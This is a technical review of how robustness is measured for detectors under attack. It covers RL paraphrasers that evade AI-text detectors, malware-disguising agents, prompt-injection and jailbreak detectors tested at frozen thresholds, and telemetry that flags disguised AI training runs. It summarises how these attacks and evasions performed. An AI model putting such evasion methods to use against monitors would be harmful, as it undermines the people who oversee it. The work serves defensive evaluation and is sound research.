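*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measures how quickly a new attacker learns to evade a detector that no longer changes. The detectors look for Twitter accounts that take part in state-run influence campaigns. Each one reads an account's posts one at a time and decides after each post whether to wait, flag the account or pass it as genuine. The simulated attacker chooses each post's emotion and timing and whether it is a retweet, and a fixed language model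 writes the text.

The researchers froze four detectors and trained new attackers against each for 100 iterations, with five random seeds. The attackers had three starting points: a copy of the behaviour in archived campaigns, a copy with extra training to attract reactions, and a copy with extra training to evade a separate detector. Each cell below gives the original attacker's miss rate, then the new attacker's. The number in brackets is the iteration at which the new attacker's miss rate on validation data first exceeded 0.5.

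| Detector trained on | Copied behaviour | Trained for reactions | Trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.41 → 0.78 (18) | 0.28 → 0.52 (41) | 0.46 → 0.81 (14) |
| One kind of adaptive attacker | 0.33 → 0.64 (29) | 0.24 → 0.41 (67) | 0.19 → 0.31 (never) |
| Ten simulated attackers, random order | 0.22 → 0.37 (72) | 0.17 → 0.26 (never) | 0.21 → 0.34 (81) |
| Ten simulated attackers, easiest first | 0.15 → 0.23 (never) | 0.12 → 0.18 (never) | 0.16 → 0.22 (never) |

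The worst final miss rate was 0.23 for the best detector and 0.81 for the weakest, which was trained only on archived campaigns. The starting point mattered a good deal, since using only the attackers trained for reactions would have lowered the weakest detector's worst rate to 0.52. The comparison seems fair because the four detectors had similar false-alarm rates in the main experiment, between 10% and 13%. But those rates are far above the 1% or less that many operators want.

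Much like a threshold on an account's score, the 0.5 line on the miss rate turns a gradual rise into a single event. If the line had been at 0.2, the best detector would probably have failed the test against two of the three attackers.

Three of the attackers crossed a miss rate of 0.5 on validation data but ended with miss rates of 0.34 to 0.41 on held-out data, which may be harder for the attacker. A brief fluctuation alone is unlikely to explain the crossings, because the researchers averaged the validation miss rate over a window of 80.

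Against the best detector, 100 iterations raised the miss rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. The starting and final values don't show whether it was still rising, and Tian and Rizoiu limit their conclusion to 100 iterations. They used a better stopping rule when they trained attackers and detectors together, ending training once the rewards and the miss rate hardly changed between two consecutive windows of iterations. Applying that rule to the new attackers would show whether the miss rate had leveled off at 0.23.

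### Training length and query limits

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained a model to disguise Android malware. At each step, the model either inserts a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the malware to the classifier, which returns only a verdict. They trained it on a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker controls, in 50 updates of 500 attempts each. They then used it against a different classifier, with at most 20 submissions per app. Like Li and colleagues, they tested only on malware that every classifier flagged before the attack.

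Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, with ten seeds each, the mean ASR was 78.8%, compared with 59.4% for an attacker that chose its moves at random. When the surrogate and target differed only in their training data, the mean ASR was 96.6%, compared with 62.6% for the random attacker. An attacker-training curve for this system would therefore start near 60%. Training added about 19 points across all combinations and 34 points when only the training data differed.

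The query limit can change which attack looks best. McFadden and colleagues also took files that had evaded the surrogate and gave them to the target unchanged, which succeeded 43.3% of the time. The trained model overtook this simpler method within three queries on average. With a limit of one query, the simpler method could therefore have ranked higher.

The experiment can't separate the effect of REPLICANT's design from that of its longer training. The researchers adapted five other attack designs to the same task and credit REPLICANT's lead to its architecture and reward. But REPLICANT trained on 25,000 attempts, while three of the others trained on 1,000 and reached 57% to 60%. A fourth, MEME, reached 73.2% after only 6,144 individual steps, and a single REPLICANT attempt can last 100 steps. Training every system until its curve flattened could separate the two effects.

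### Choosing an attacker by its training scores

Researchers often choose among versions of an attacker using a number already recorded during training. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase AI-written text so that AI-text detectors would classify it as human-written. The reward was higher when two detectors gave the paraphrase low scores and when its meaning stayed close to the original. They compared four short runs with different weights on these two parts to help choose the reward.

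The best setting, with a weight of 0.1 on similarity, had a mean detector score of 0.226 and an "evasion rate" of 0.774. In all four runs, the evasion rate is exactly one minus the mean score, so it isn't the share of texts scoring below a threshold. If every text scored 0.226, all of them would evade at τ = 0.5 and none at τ = 0.2. If 22.6% of texts scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be the same, but 77.4% would evade at both thresholds.

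Ranganath and Ramesh next compared saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, at a 1% FPR. They used 1,000 human texts, 1,000 AI texts and three detectors.

| Checkpoint | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity reward | 0.460 | 8.9% |
| Similarity weight 0.1 | 0.546 | 5.0% |
| Similarity weight 0.1, replicate | 0.554 | 6.3% |

A lower AUROC or TPR means a stronger attack. The checkpoint without the similarity reward has the lowest AUROC, but the setting already chosen from the training scores has the lowest TPR. The TPR matters more to an operator working at a 1% FPR, though it is a rough figure because about ten human texts determine each threshold.

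On the full test set, with 15,310 human texts and four detectors, the final model cut the mean TPR from 45.0% to 2.4%. The paper reports this as an ASR of 97.6%, which includes the 55% of texts the detectors missed before any attack. Among the texts they flagged before the attack, the ASR is about 95%.

The final model's results also differ from those of the checkpoint in the selection test. On the same three detectors, TPR was 0.2% for the final model and 5.0% for the checkpoint, while AUROC was 0.28 and 0.55. A language-model judge rated the final model's writing 2.5 out of 5 and the checkpoint's 4.1. These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. Most likely, the final model was trained further with the same reward. If so, the selection test supports the choice of reward but provides little evidence about the final model, which produced the main result.

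### When more training makes a classifier less robust

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained image classifiers against an attacker who could change each pixel by a small amount. Robustness on test images peaked partway through training and then declined, although the networks kept getting better at resisting attacks on the training images. The researchers called this robust overfitting. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep improving, or at least do no worse, with longer training.

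| Image dataset | Pixel limit | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robustness peaked shortly after the training program first reduced its update size at epoch 100 (the 100th pass through the training data). Reducing it more gradually gave smoother curves with the same decline. Larger networks were more robust overall but also lost robustness after their peak.

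*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is worse when the attacker may make larger changes, and fairly mild at 2/255. If images made from malware behave like photographs, the detectors that Li and colleagues trained at 8/255 are the ones to check for an earlier peak. Li and colleagues use the similar phrase "robustness overfitting" for a different problem, in which a detector resists changes of the size it trained on but not larger ones.

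A related effect can occur without adversarial training. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) trained networks to classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and tested them after every epoch. Longer training made them more vulnerable to attack, and the paper advises stopping when accuracy under attack is highest and ordinary accuracy is already close to its final level.

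There is less evidence for security classifiers, and most of it concerns rounds of retraining. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android malware classifiers over 15 rounds. Each round, they trained a new white-box attacker and added its evading files to the classifier's training data. The attack success rate fell over the rounds, to a mean of 9.9% for REPLICANT's white-box version. This isn't strong evidence against robust overfitting in malware detectors, because every round supplied new attacked files, whereas Rice and colleagues' networks trained repeatedly on the same images.

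The same experiment shows how a weak attacker can produce a false plateau. With a constant training budget, the attackers found fewer and fewer new evasions, but the number recovered when the researchers doubled the budget every five rounds.

| Round | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evasions, constant budget | 15,776 | 1,930 | 865 | 134 | 88 | 82 |
| New evasions, growing budget | 16,209 | 1,717 | 1,998 | 541 | 3,444 | 221 |

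A developer who looked only at the constant-budget row might have stopped at round 11, believing that hardly any weaknesses remained.

The choice of attack used to measure evasion matters just as much. McFadden and colleagues also hardened classifiers against APG, an older attack that greedily picks whichever change looks most effective. A random forest hardened against APG let through 7.8% of the malware altered by APG, but 77.4% of the malware altered by REPLICANT. Even hardening against REPLICANT depended on covering the code pieces available to the attacker. When the researchers withheld half of the pieces from hardening, the ASR was 8.7% for attackers limited to the half used in hardening and 91.3% for attackers with all of them.

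Later training can also undo robustness. Over three years, the average white-box ASR against hardened classifiers was 0.1% without retraining and 19.4% with monthly retraining on ordinary apps. Adding newly attacked malware each month kept the average at 0.6% and preserved nearly all of the gain in detection. The attackers learned only in the original training period and did not adapt to the changed classifiers, which presumably explains why 0.1% is so far below the 9.9% measured earlier.

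*More Is Never Less* (2026) attacks malware detectors that are retrained monthly. It repeats the attack in each of 30 test months because robustness may change with every update. In one experiment, the altered files never enter the retraining data, so the results describe each deployed version, not the attack's effect on later versions. Because some detectors flag only a handful of malicious files in a month, the paper pools all the months and divides total evasions by the total number of files flagged before the attack. The pooled rate is steadier than a monthly curve, but it can hide a loss of robustness after a particular update.

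### Choosing the best checkpoint

If robustness peaks before the end of training, a developer should keep an earlier checkpoint. But choosing it on the test data favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true ASR of 20%, and a researcher measures each on a different set of 200 files. Sampling error alone would make the lowest measured ASR about 15% and the highest about 25%. A defender who reports the best checkpoint would therefore report about 15%, while an attacker choosing among 20 equally good checkpoints of an attack model would report about 25%. Using the same 200 files for every checkpoint correlates the errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

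The attacker did evade the classifier on those files, but it is a mistake to expect the same evasion rate on new ones. A real attacker could try all 20 models on each new file and would then do better than with any single model, but the extra queries should count toward the query budget.

Rice and colleagues' early peak was not luck, because they could come close to it without using the test images. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that had the lowest error on them. Its error on the attacked test images was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test images. However, checkpoint choice explained the apparent advance of a newer method called TRADES. Its published error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint, and in Rice and colleagues' reproduction its error was 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial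 training reached 42.3% when they chose its checkpoint in the same way.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found the opposite situation in detectors that search computer logs for intrusions. Their comparison included no evasion attacks. They trained 40 networks for each of four combinations of detector and dataset and saved seven checkpoints of each. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the attack campaigns with fewer false alarms.

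| Detector and dataset | Best on test labels | Best epoch for the other 39 networks | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

The middle column shows whether the peaks are real or due to luck. If some earlier epoch were generally better, choosing it from the results of the other 39 networks would recover most of the advantage. Instead, the results stay within 0.04 of the last epoch, so most of the advantage in the first column comes from picking a favourable epoch for each network. The order of the two detectors on each dataset didn't change, but their apparent performance fell by almost half.

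Luck probably mattered more here because the result depended on so few test cases. On CADETS, only 46 of about 357,000 scored items had the relevant attack label, whereas image tests average over thousands of cases. Moon and colleagues found that the published code of four detectors used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a model or a threshold.

A checkpoint chosen without test labels can still be a poor choice. In a side experiment, a rule that picked the checkpoint with the lowest error on benign validation data chose the first checkpoint for six of ten networks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes a procedure better suited to robustness: attacking a validation set after every epoch, using the results to decide when to stop training, and then evaluating the final model with stronger attacks.

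### Checks on a curve

Researchers can check whether an attack has stopped improving by running it well past the point where its curve flattens. If the training program shrinks its updates over time, as REPLICANT's does, they need to repeat the training with a longer schedule, because steps added at the end would change almost nothing.

The attack program should keep the lowest-scoring version found so far, so that success can't fall as the number of steps rises. A curve that falls anyway points to a fault like the one in PhishIntention's test code, where later steps undid earlier successes. Removing the limit on changes is another useful test. Without that limit, evasion is always possible unless the detector flags everything, so an ASR that stays below 100% means the search is failing.

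Repeated runs show only the variation that comes from the steps being repeated. Ranganath and Ramesh generated paraphrases of the full test set three times, and the mean TPR varied by about 0.1 percentage points. All three runs used the same trained model, so this variation comes from generating the paraphrases, not from training. The two checkpoints with the same reward in their selection test differed by 1.3 points. Moon and colleagues ask researchers to state which sources of randomness vary and to report the number of runs, the mean, an interval, and the lowest and highest results.

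Averaging the runs into one curve can also hide their peaks. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), which covers image classifiers and forecasting models trained with 100 seeds each, notes that different seeds may converge at different rates. If robustness peaks at epoch 20 in one run and at epoch 60 in another, the average has a lower and broader peak than either. Plotting the runs individually shows both peaks.

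The distribution of scores provides information that the ASR omits. After the StealthRL attack, Binoculars and a RoBERTa-based classifier each flagged 0.2% of AI texts at a 1% FPR, but their AUROCs were 0.055 and 0.691, respectively. Binoculars scored attacked texts lower than human texts in about 95% of pairs, so lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms. The RoBERTa classifier still scored AI texts higher in about 69% of pairs, although it flagged only 2.2% of them at a 5% FPR. A third detector, MAGE, flagged 8.9% of AI texts at a 1% FPR and 27.2% at a 5% FPR.

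A stated budget should cover training as well as the final attack. Ranganath and Ramesh describe their attack as needing one paraphrase per text and no detector queries during evaluation. But training used about 240,000 paraphrases scored by two detectors, with eight paraphrases for each of 10,000 texts in each of three epochs. An operator who limits or monitors queries might notice that many. They also used Binoculars to compare checkpoints, but held out MAGE for the final evaluation, so a limit on queries to MAGE would not have affected the attack.

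## Tests of a fixed threshold on new kinds of input

Operators usually keep a threshold for months while new kinds of input arrive. In a frozen-threshold test, researchers imitate this by setting τ on one benign dataset, for instance at a 1% FPR, and then measuring the miss rate and FPR on other datasets without adjusting τ. They need both rates because a general rise in scores lowers the miss rate but raises the FPR.

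Most of these tests use published attacks that nobody has tuned against the detector being tested. The miss rates therefore measure the share of attacks that get through before an attacker tries to evade it.

### Prompt-injection detectors with a threshold from direct prompts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each one's threshold to give a 1% FPR on 399 benign prompts of the kind people type directly into a chatbot. A fourth detector was a general-purpose language model that was asked whether an input contained an injection, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no".

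The four kinds of attack were direct injections, harmful content such as scams inserted into emails and tables, instructions added to the same documents to change the model's task (for example, making it answer in another language), and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules.

| | ProtectAI-v2 (τ = 0.028) | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M (τ = 0.004) | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M (τ = 0.021) | Language-model judge |
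|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Harmful content in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Task changes in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| **FPR** | | | | |
| Direct prompts (used to set τ) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
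| Benign prompts from the jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Benign prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The three released detectors' miss rates range from 1.0% to 96.7%, but new kinds of input explain only part of that range. All three missed more than half of the direct injections even in the dataset used to set the threshold.

ProtectAI-v2 did worse than chance on documents, flagging 30.7% of those with a task-changing instruction and 39.7% of those without one. In a separate experiment, harmlessly worded instructions had a mean score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document.

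Resetting τ on the benign documents restored the 1% FPR but raised the miss rates for task-changing instructions to 99.3%, 96.0% and 100%. The frozen thresholds had caught more attacks only because they also flagged more benign documents.

The judge failed differently, because it usually ranked documents attacked with the task-changing instructions above clean ones (AUROC 0.909) but still missed 80.5% of the attacked documents. Biswas concludes that the scores still separated the two classes and only τ was in the wrong place. The FPR partly supports this. It had fallen to 0.1%, about one document in 778, so the operator could have lowered τ and stayed within the 1% limit. However, the paper doesn't report how many attacks the judge would then have caught.

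The miss rate also depended on which benign data was used to set the threshold, even when the attacks stayed the same. Biswas set ProtectAI-v2's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on each of four benign datasets, then measured misses on the same direct injections. The miss rate was 54.8% when the threshold was set on direct prompts, 55.9% on the jailbreak dataset's benign prompts, 82.5% on documents and 95.4% on benign prompts containing suspicious words.

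Sampling error adds to this, as it does for malware thresholds. One per cent of 399 prompts is about four, so four prompts determine each threshold in the table. With four false alarms, the 95% interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%. The paper's confidence intervals for the miss rates omit this uncertainty because they come from resampling the attacks with τ fixed.

### Are the misses really near-certain?

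The paper's headline claim is that when these detectors miss an attack, they miss it with near-certainty. It rests on a measure called severity, the mean of $1-p$ over the set $M$ of missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's estimate of the probability of an attack. A missed attack has $p<\tau$ by definition, so

$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)\;>\;1-\tau.$$

With thresholds this low, severity could hardly have been anything but high.

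| Detector | τ | Severity must exceed | Reported severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 to 0.996 |

Biswas concedes that the low thresholds account for part of the result, but argues that the missed attacks scored well below τ. The reported severities correspond to mean scores of about 0.001 to 0.010, between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold. The difference is real, but whether half of τ is far below it depends on the scale. Taking the eighth root of every score and of τ would not change any decision. It would, however, move the larger Prompt-Guard-2's threshold from 0.004 to 0.50 and a missed attack's score from 0.002 to 0.46, which looks borderline.

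The attacks this detector caught are a better comparison. The paper also reports a calibration error for attacks alone, which equals one minus their mean score. For the task-changing instructions it is 0.997, so the mean score of all 150 attacks, caught and missed, was about 0.003. The 46 the detector caught can have averaged no more than about 0.008, so by the same measure it was "near-certain" that the attacks it flagged were harmless.

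Two earlier versions of the experiment support the same conclusion. Both gave severities near 0.99, and Biswas discarded both as invalid, one because many of its "attacks" were harmless requests, such as asking for a book recommendation.

The claim does hold for an application that uses $p$ literally as the probability of an attack. Such an application would treat a missed injection as safe and would not send it to a person for review. For an application that only compares the score with τ, severity adds very little information beyond the miss rate. It would be more useful to know how many extra false alarms would result from catching the missed attacks.

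The paper makes a stronger criticism of ordinary calibration error, which groups inputs by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual share of attacks. On documents with harmful content, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of only 0.062, which might pass an audit. But only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have an error of 0.072. When attacks are rare, a detector can have a low calibration error while missing nearly all of them.

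### Thresholds from tidy data and from real users

Developers often set τ on curated collections of benign prompts, which are cleaner than what people actually type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal activity. They set τ to give a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. On one collection of real prompts, the MTK detector's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second collection, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

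Setting the threshold τ on curated prompts also made detection look better. With the language model Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families, but at an actual FPR of 23.6%. Setting τ on real users' prompts lowered the FPR to 5.4% and the average TPR to 57.0%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts still gave a lower FPR than the curated prompts did, so adding more curated prompts would not have fixed the problem.

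In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 of 0.988 and an FPR of 1.2% on test data similar to its training data. At the same threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31.4% of benign prompts chosen from public collections because they mentioned topics such as security or system prompts. Such prompts make up a smaller share of ordinary traffic. If they were one prompt in fifty, the overall FPR would rise from 1.2% to about 1.8%.

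No threshold solved the problem. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR on these prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In one run, 32% of a larger set of security-related prompts scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1, so moving τ between 0.1 and 0.9 changed few decisions.

This also explains why the threshold that maximised F1 on validation data varied so much. Over the five runs it was 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, while F1 stayed almost constant. An attacker might have to push a score below 0.01 in one version and only below 0.904 in another. As with PDFrate, ordinary accuracy reflects little of this difference. Shire and Kim didn't, however, test attackers who respond to the detector.

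Withholding whole datasets from training is a harsher test than splitting the data at random. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of prompts and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity. The AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used only for testing. A classifier can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from, since many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the FPR was 0.4% on one withheld set of benign instructions and 17.4% on withheld business emails.

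A language-model judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has no adjustable threshold, but rewording its instructions has an effect similar to moving one. Fomin tried four wordings with the same model. The TPR on injections hidden in other text ranged from 11% at a 1.4% FPR to 93% at an 18.9% FPR. The most sensitive wording flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. An operator who rewrites a judge's instructions therefore needs to measure the FPR again.

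*PIShield* reports less fragile thresholds, with low false-positive and miss rates over a range of values on each of its datasets. If those ranges overlap, one frozen threshold would work for every dataset. But the miss rates are averages over eight attacks, so they could be low even if one attack usually gets through.

### What AUROC guarantees

AUROC uses no threshold, so it can't show whether τ is in the right place. It does limit what any threshold can achieve. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $t$ the TPR at an FPR of $f$. A missed attack scores below every benign input that the detector flags, so at least $f(1-t)$ of all pairs are in the wrong order. A flagged attack scores above every benign input that the detector passes, so at least $t(1-f)$ are in the right order. Together these give

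$$1-\frac{1-A}{f}\;\le\;t\;\le\;\frac{A}{1-f}.$$

At a 1% FPR, the lower bound on the TPR is above zero only if the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Joyce and colleagues' malware classifier has an AUROC of 0.9949, which guarantees a TPR of at least 49% at that FPR, and its actual TPR is 94%. The judge's AUROC of 0.909 is too low to guarantee a TPR above zero. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, its TPR at a 1% FPR would be about 33%. Moving τ to reach that FPR would then still leave about two-thirds of the task-changing instructions undetected, so the threshold may not have been the judge's only problem.

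Tehabsim and colleagues found a case in which AUROC was even more misleading. On one family of jailbreaks, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-2. If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, the TPR would be about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%, but the measured TPR was 11.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, which meant 38 false alarms instead of 27 in a test set of 500 benign prompts, the TPR was 100%. The attacks in this family share one request and differ mainly in an added string of characters, so they presumably get similar scores and cross the threshold nearly together.

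A stricter FPR widened the gap between how well detectors ranked inputs and how many attacks they caught. At a target FPR of 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internal activity had an average TPR above 41.6%, although their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962. Operators may want a target of 1% or lower, since *PromptShield* describes even a 3% FPR as too high for a deployed detector.

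AUROC is still useful for comparing how well detectors rank inputs, because it doesn't depend on the scale of their scores or the choice of τ. It can also show when changing the threshold won't be enough. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on task-changing instructions, so by the right-hand bound no threshold could catch more than 43% of them at a 1% FPR, and an operator would need a different detector. If AUROC is high but TPR is low, it's worth trying a new threshold first.

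### Alternatives from research on AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text need a low FPR because a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes a weighted AUROC that averages the TPR over each FPR $f$ with weight proportional to $2^{-f/0.05}$, so the weight halves each time the FPR rises by five percentage points. Half of the weight falls on FPRs below 5%, but only 13% falls on FPRs below 1%. An operator who works at a 1% FPR would learn more from the TPR at that FPR.

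Their second measure is stability. For each scenario, such as a writing style or the language model that wrote the text, they find the threshold that maximizes TPR minus FPR and record the FPR there. The stability score is $2^{-\sigma/0.1}$, where σ is the standard deviation of these FPRs. The final score is the average weighted AUROC multiplied by the stability score, so poor stability lowers it even when the detector ranks texts well.

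The final score can reverse a ranking based on AUROC. On text from the language model Mistral 7B, the detector Binoculars had a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.906 versus 0.892) but a lower final score (0.274 versus 0.386). Their stability scores imply that the FPR varied by about 11 percentage points for Binoculars (0.462) and 7 for Fast-DetectGPT (0.621). On Reddit posts, Binoculars had the highest AUROC of seven detectors and the lowest final score.

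However, the stability score refits the threshold for every scenario, so it can miss serious failures of a fixed threshold. Suppose news articles, both human-written and AI-written, score 0.2 higher than product reviews. The best threshold for news is then also 0.2 higher, the FPR is the same, and the detector gets a perfect stability score. But an operator who kept the threshold chosen for reviews could flag a large share of human-written news. Ayoobi and colleagues rightly say that a deployed detector needs a threshold fixed in advance, but testing such a threshold requires keeping it the same across scenarios, as Biswas and Tehabsim and colleagues did.

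Reporting both AUROC and the attack success rate is more informative than reporting either alone. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained language models to paraphrase AI-written text, an approach similar to StealthRL's. It trained one model against each of six detectors and tested the models on 300 texts. Its "attack success rate" is the share of all AI texts that a detector classifies as human, so it is a miss rate. The table shows four detectors, each facing the model trained against it.

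| Detector | Miss rate before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4.0% → 92.3% | 1.00 → 0.79 |
| Originality.ai | 0% → 94.0% | 1.00 → 0.80 |
| Sapling | 2.0% → 98.3% | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| OpenAI's detector | 100% → 95.7% | 0.62 → 0.77 |

After the attack, all the miss rates are above 90%, but as in the StealthRL experiment, a lower threshold would help some detectors more than others. GPTZero still ranked 79% of pairs correctly, whereas Sapling ranked 88% incorrectly. GPTZero's AUROC doesn't show how many detections it could recover at an acceptable FPR.

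OpenAI's detector missed every AI text before the paraphrasing attack and 95.7% of them afterwards, so the high miss rate is not evidence that the attack worked. Paraphrasing made the texts slightly easier to detect, and the AUROC also rose. An attack success rate computed only on texts flagged beforehand would have been undefined, because there were none, and this would have alerted readers to the problem.

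### Withheld families of evasion

Evaluators can withhold some kinds of evasion from training, just as they can withhold datasets. If they don't, a high detection rate may only mean that the detector was trained on similar evasions. The detector in *PIDS-Bench*, for example, caught 98.7% of attacks with disguised characters, but its training data contained the same kinds of disguise.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses readings such as power draw and memory use to judge whether a chip is training an AI model. They created 20 families of disguised training runs. For each family, they trained the classifier on ordinary workloads and the other 19 families, then tested it on the family left out.

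The classifier detected every family that it had trained on. For withheld families, its mean accuracy was 92.2% overall and 95.2% when the evader had no access to the classifier's internals. Detection was lower, between 43% and 87%, for withheld white-box families, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

Even those figures may overstate how well the classifier would perform against a determined evader. The same researchers designed all 20 families, so a withheld family may resemble those left in training more than one designed by an outsider would. The white-box evaders had also studied the previous round's version, which they evaded up to 94% of the time before retraining, and nobody designed a new attack against the retrained classifier.

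## Tests of whether an evading input still does its job

A score below τ is of little use to an attacker if the altered input no longer does what the attacker wanted. Malware may crash, a bank's logo may look wrong to its customers, and an injected instruction may become so mild that an AI agent ignores it. Another defence, such as an antivirus scanner or a human reviewer, may also catch an input that the classifier let through. If ASR is based only on scores, all these cases count as successes.

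Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four conditions for a realistic attack:

- Available transformations: the attacker can change the real input, such as a program file, and not only the numbers that the classifier computes from it.
- Preserved behaviour: the altered input does the same thing as the original.
- Plausibility: the altered input looks believable to a person who inspects it.
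- Survival of preprocessing: the change still has its effect after the system has cleaned, resized or converted the input.

Together, the conditions describe $A(x)$, the set of alterations that a test permits. Each condition can change a result considerably. For example, face alignment, a form of preprocessing, more than halved the success of a standard attack in Parlayıcı and colleagues' experiment.

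### Malware that still runs

Some published attacks never produce a program. SRL, an earlier attack that *PhantomCall* includes for comparison, evaded the MalGraph detector on 52% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. But SRL changes only the numbers that describe a program, so an attacker would have nothing to send to a victim.

PhantomCall edits real programs, and its developers tested whether the evading files still behaved like the original malware. They ran each original twice and its altered version once in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and compared the lists of Windows functions called in each run. The distance between two lists is the number of calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.

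Malware rarely behaves exactly the same way twice, so the researchers measured the distance between the two runs of each original and took the 99.5th percentile of these distances as their limit. An altered file passed if its distance from the original was below the limit.

| Detector and FPR | ASR | Evading files tested | Kept their behaviour | Evaded and kept behaviour (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
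| MalConv, 0.1% | 100% | 211 | 86.3% | 86% |
| MalConv, 1% | 98.3% | 300 | 87.0% | 86% |
| MalGraph, 0.1% | 96.8% | 300 | 90.0% | 87% |
| MalGraph, 1% | 96.9% | 300 | 93.0% | 90% |
| SAFE+GNN, 0.1% | 97.4% | 300 | 93.7% | 91% |
| SAFE+GNN, 1% | 85.0% | 295 | 97.0% | 82% |

The last column multiplies the two rates. It is approximate because the ASRs come from one version of the attack's search and the tested files may come from another. Even so, most of the evading files seem to have kept their behaviour. MalConv at a 0.1% FPR has the highest ASR in the table, but SAFE+GNN at the same FPR has the highest estimated rate of evasions that kept their behaviour.

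In total, 147 of the 1,706 tested files failed. Only about 0.5% of unaltered files would fail under this limit, so the alteration must have caused nearly all of the failures. For MalConv and MalGraph, the main cause was malware that reads data from a fixed position in its own file. The attack adds material that moves the data, so the program no longer finds it.

The behaviour test also has a threshold, and a more lenient one lets more files pass. Suppose a program makes 1,000 calls and the alteration removes the five that send stolen passwords to the attacker. The distance is only 0.005, so the file would probably pass although it had become useless. The test also covered only malware that made at least 20 calls in both original runs. For MalConv at a 0.1% FPR, all 559 attacked files evaded the detector, but only 211 qualified for the test. The other 348 may have kept their behaviour at a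 different rate.

The altered programs do less well on plausibility. Simple checks for unusual program structure caught all of them, but the checks had false positive rates of 9.5% to 17.4%, too high for most operators.

### Injections that still work

For a prompt injection, the equivalent test is whether the AI system obeys the injected instruction. Biswas's frozen thresholds let through most of the 210 injections in documents. Biswas tested all 210 by asking two small open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the document containing each injection. A program checked for obvious signs of success, such as emoji or a summary in another language, and a separate language model judged the less obvious cases. Biswas then subtracted from the success rate the rate at which the models showed the same behaviour without an injection, which was close to zero.

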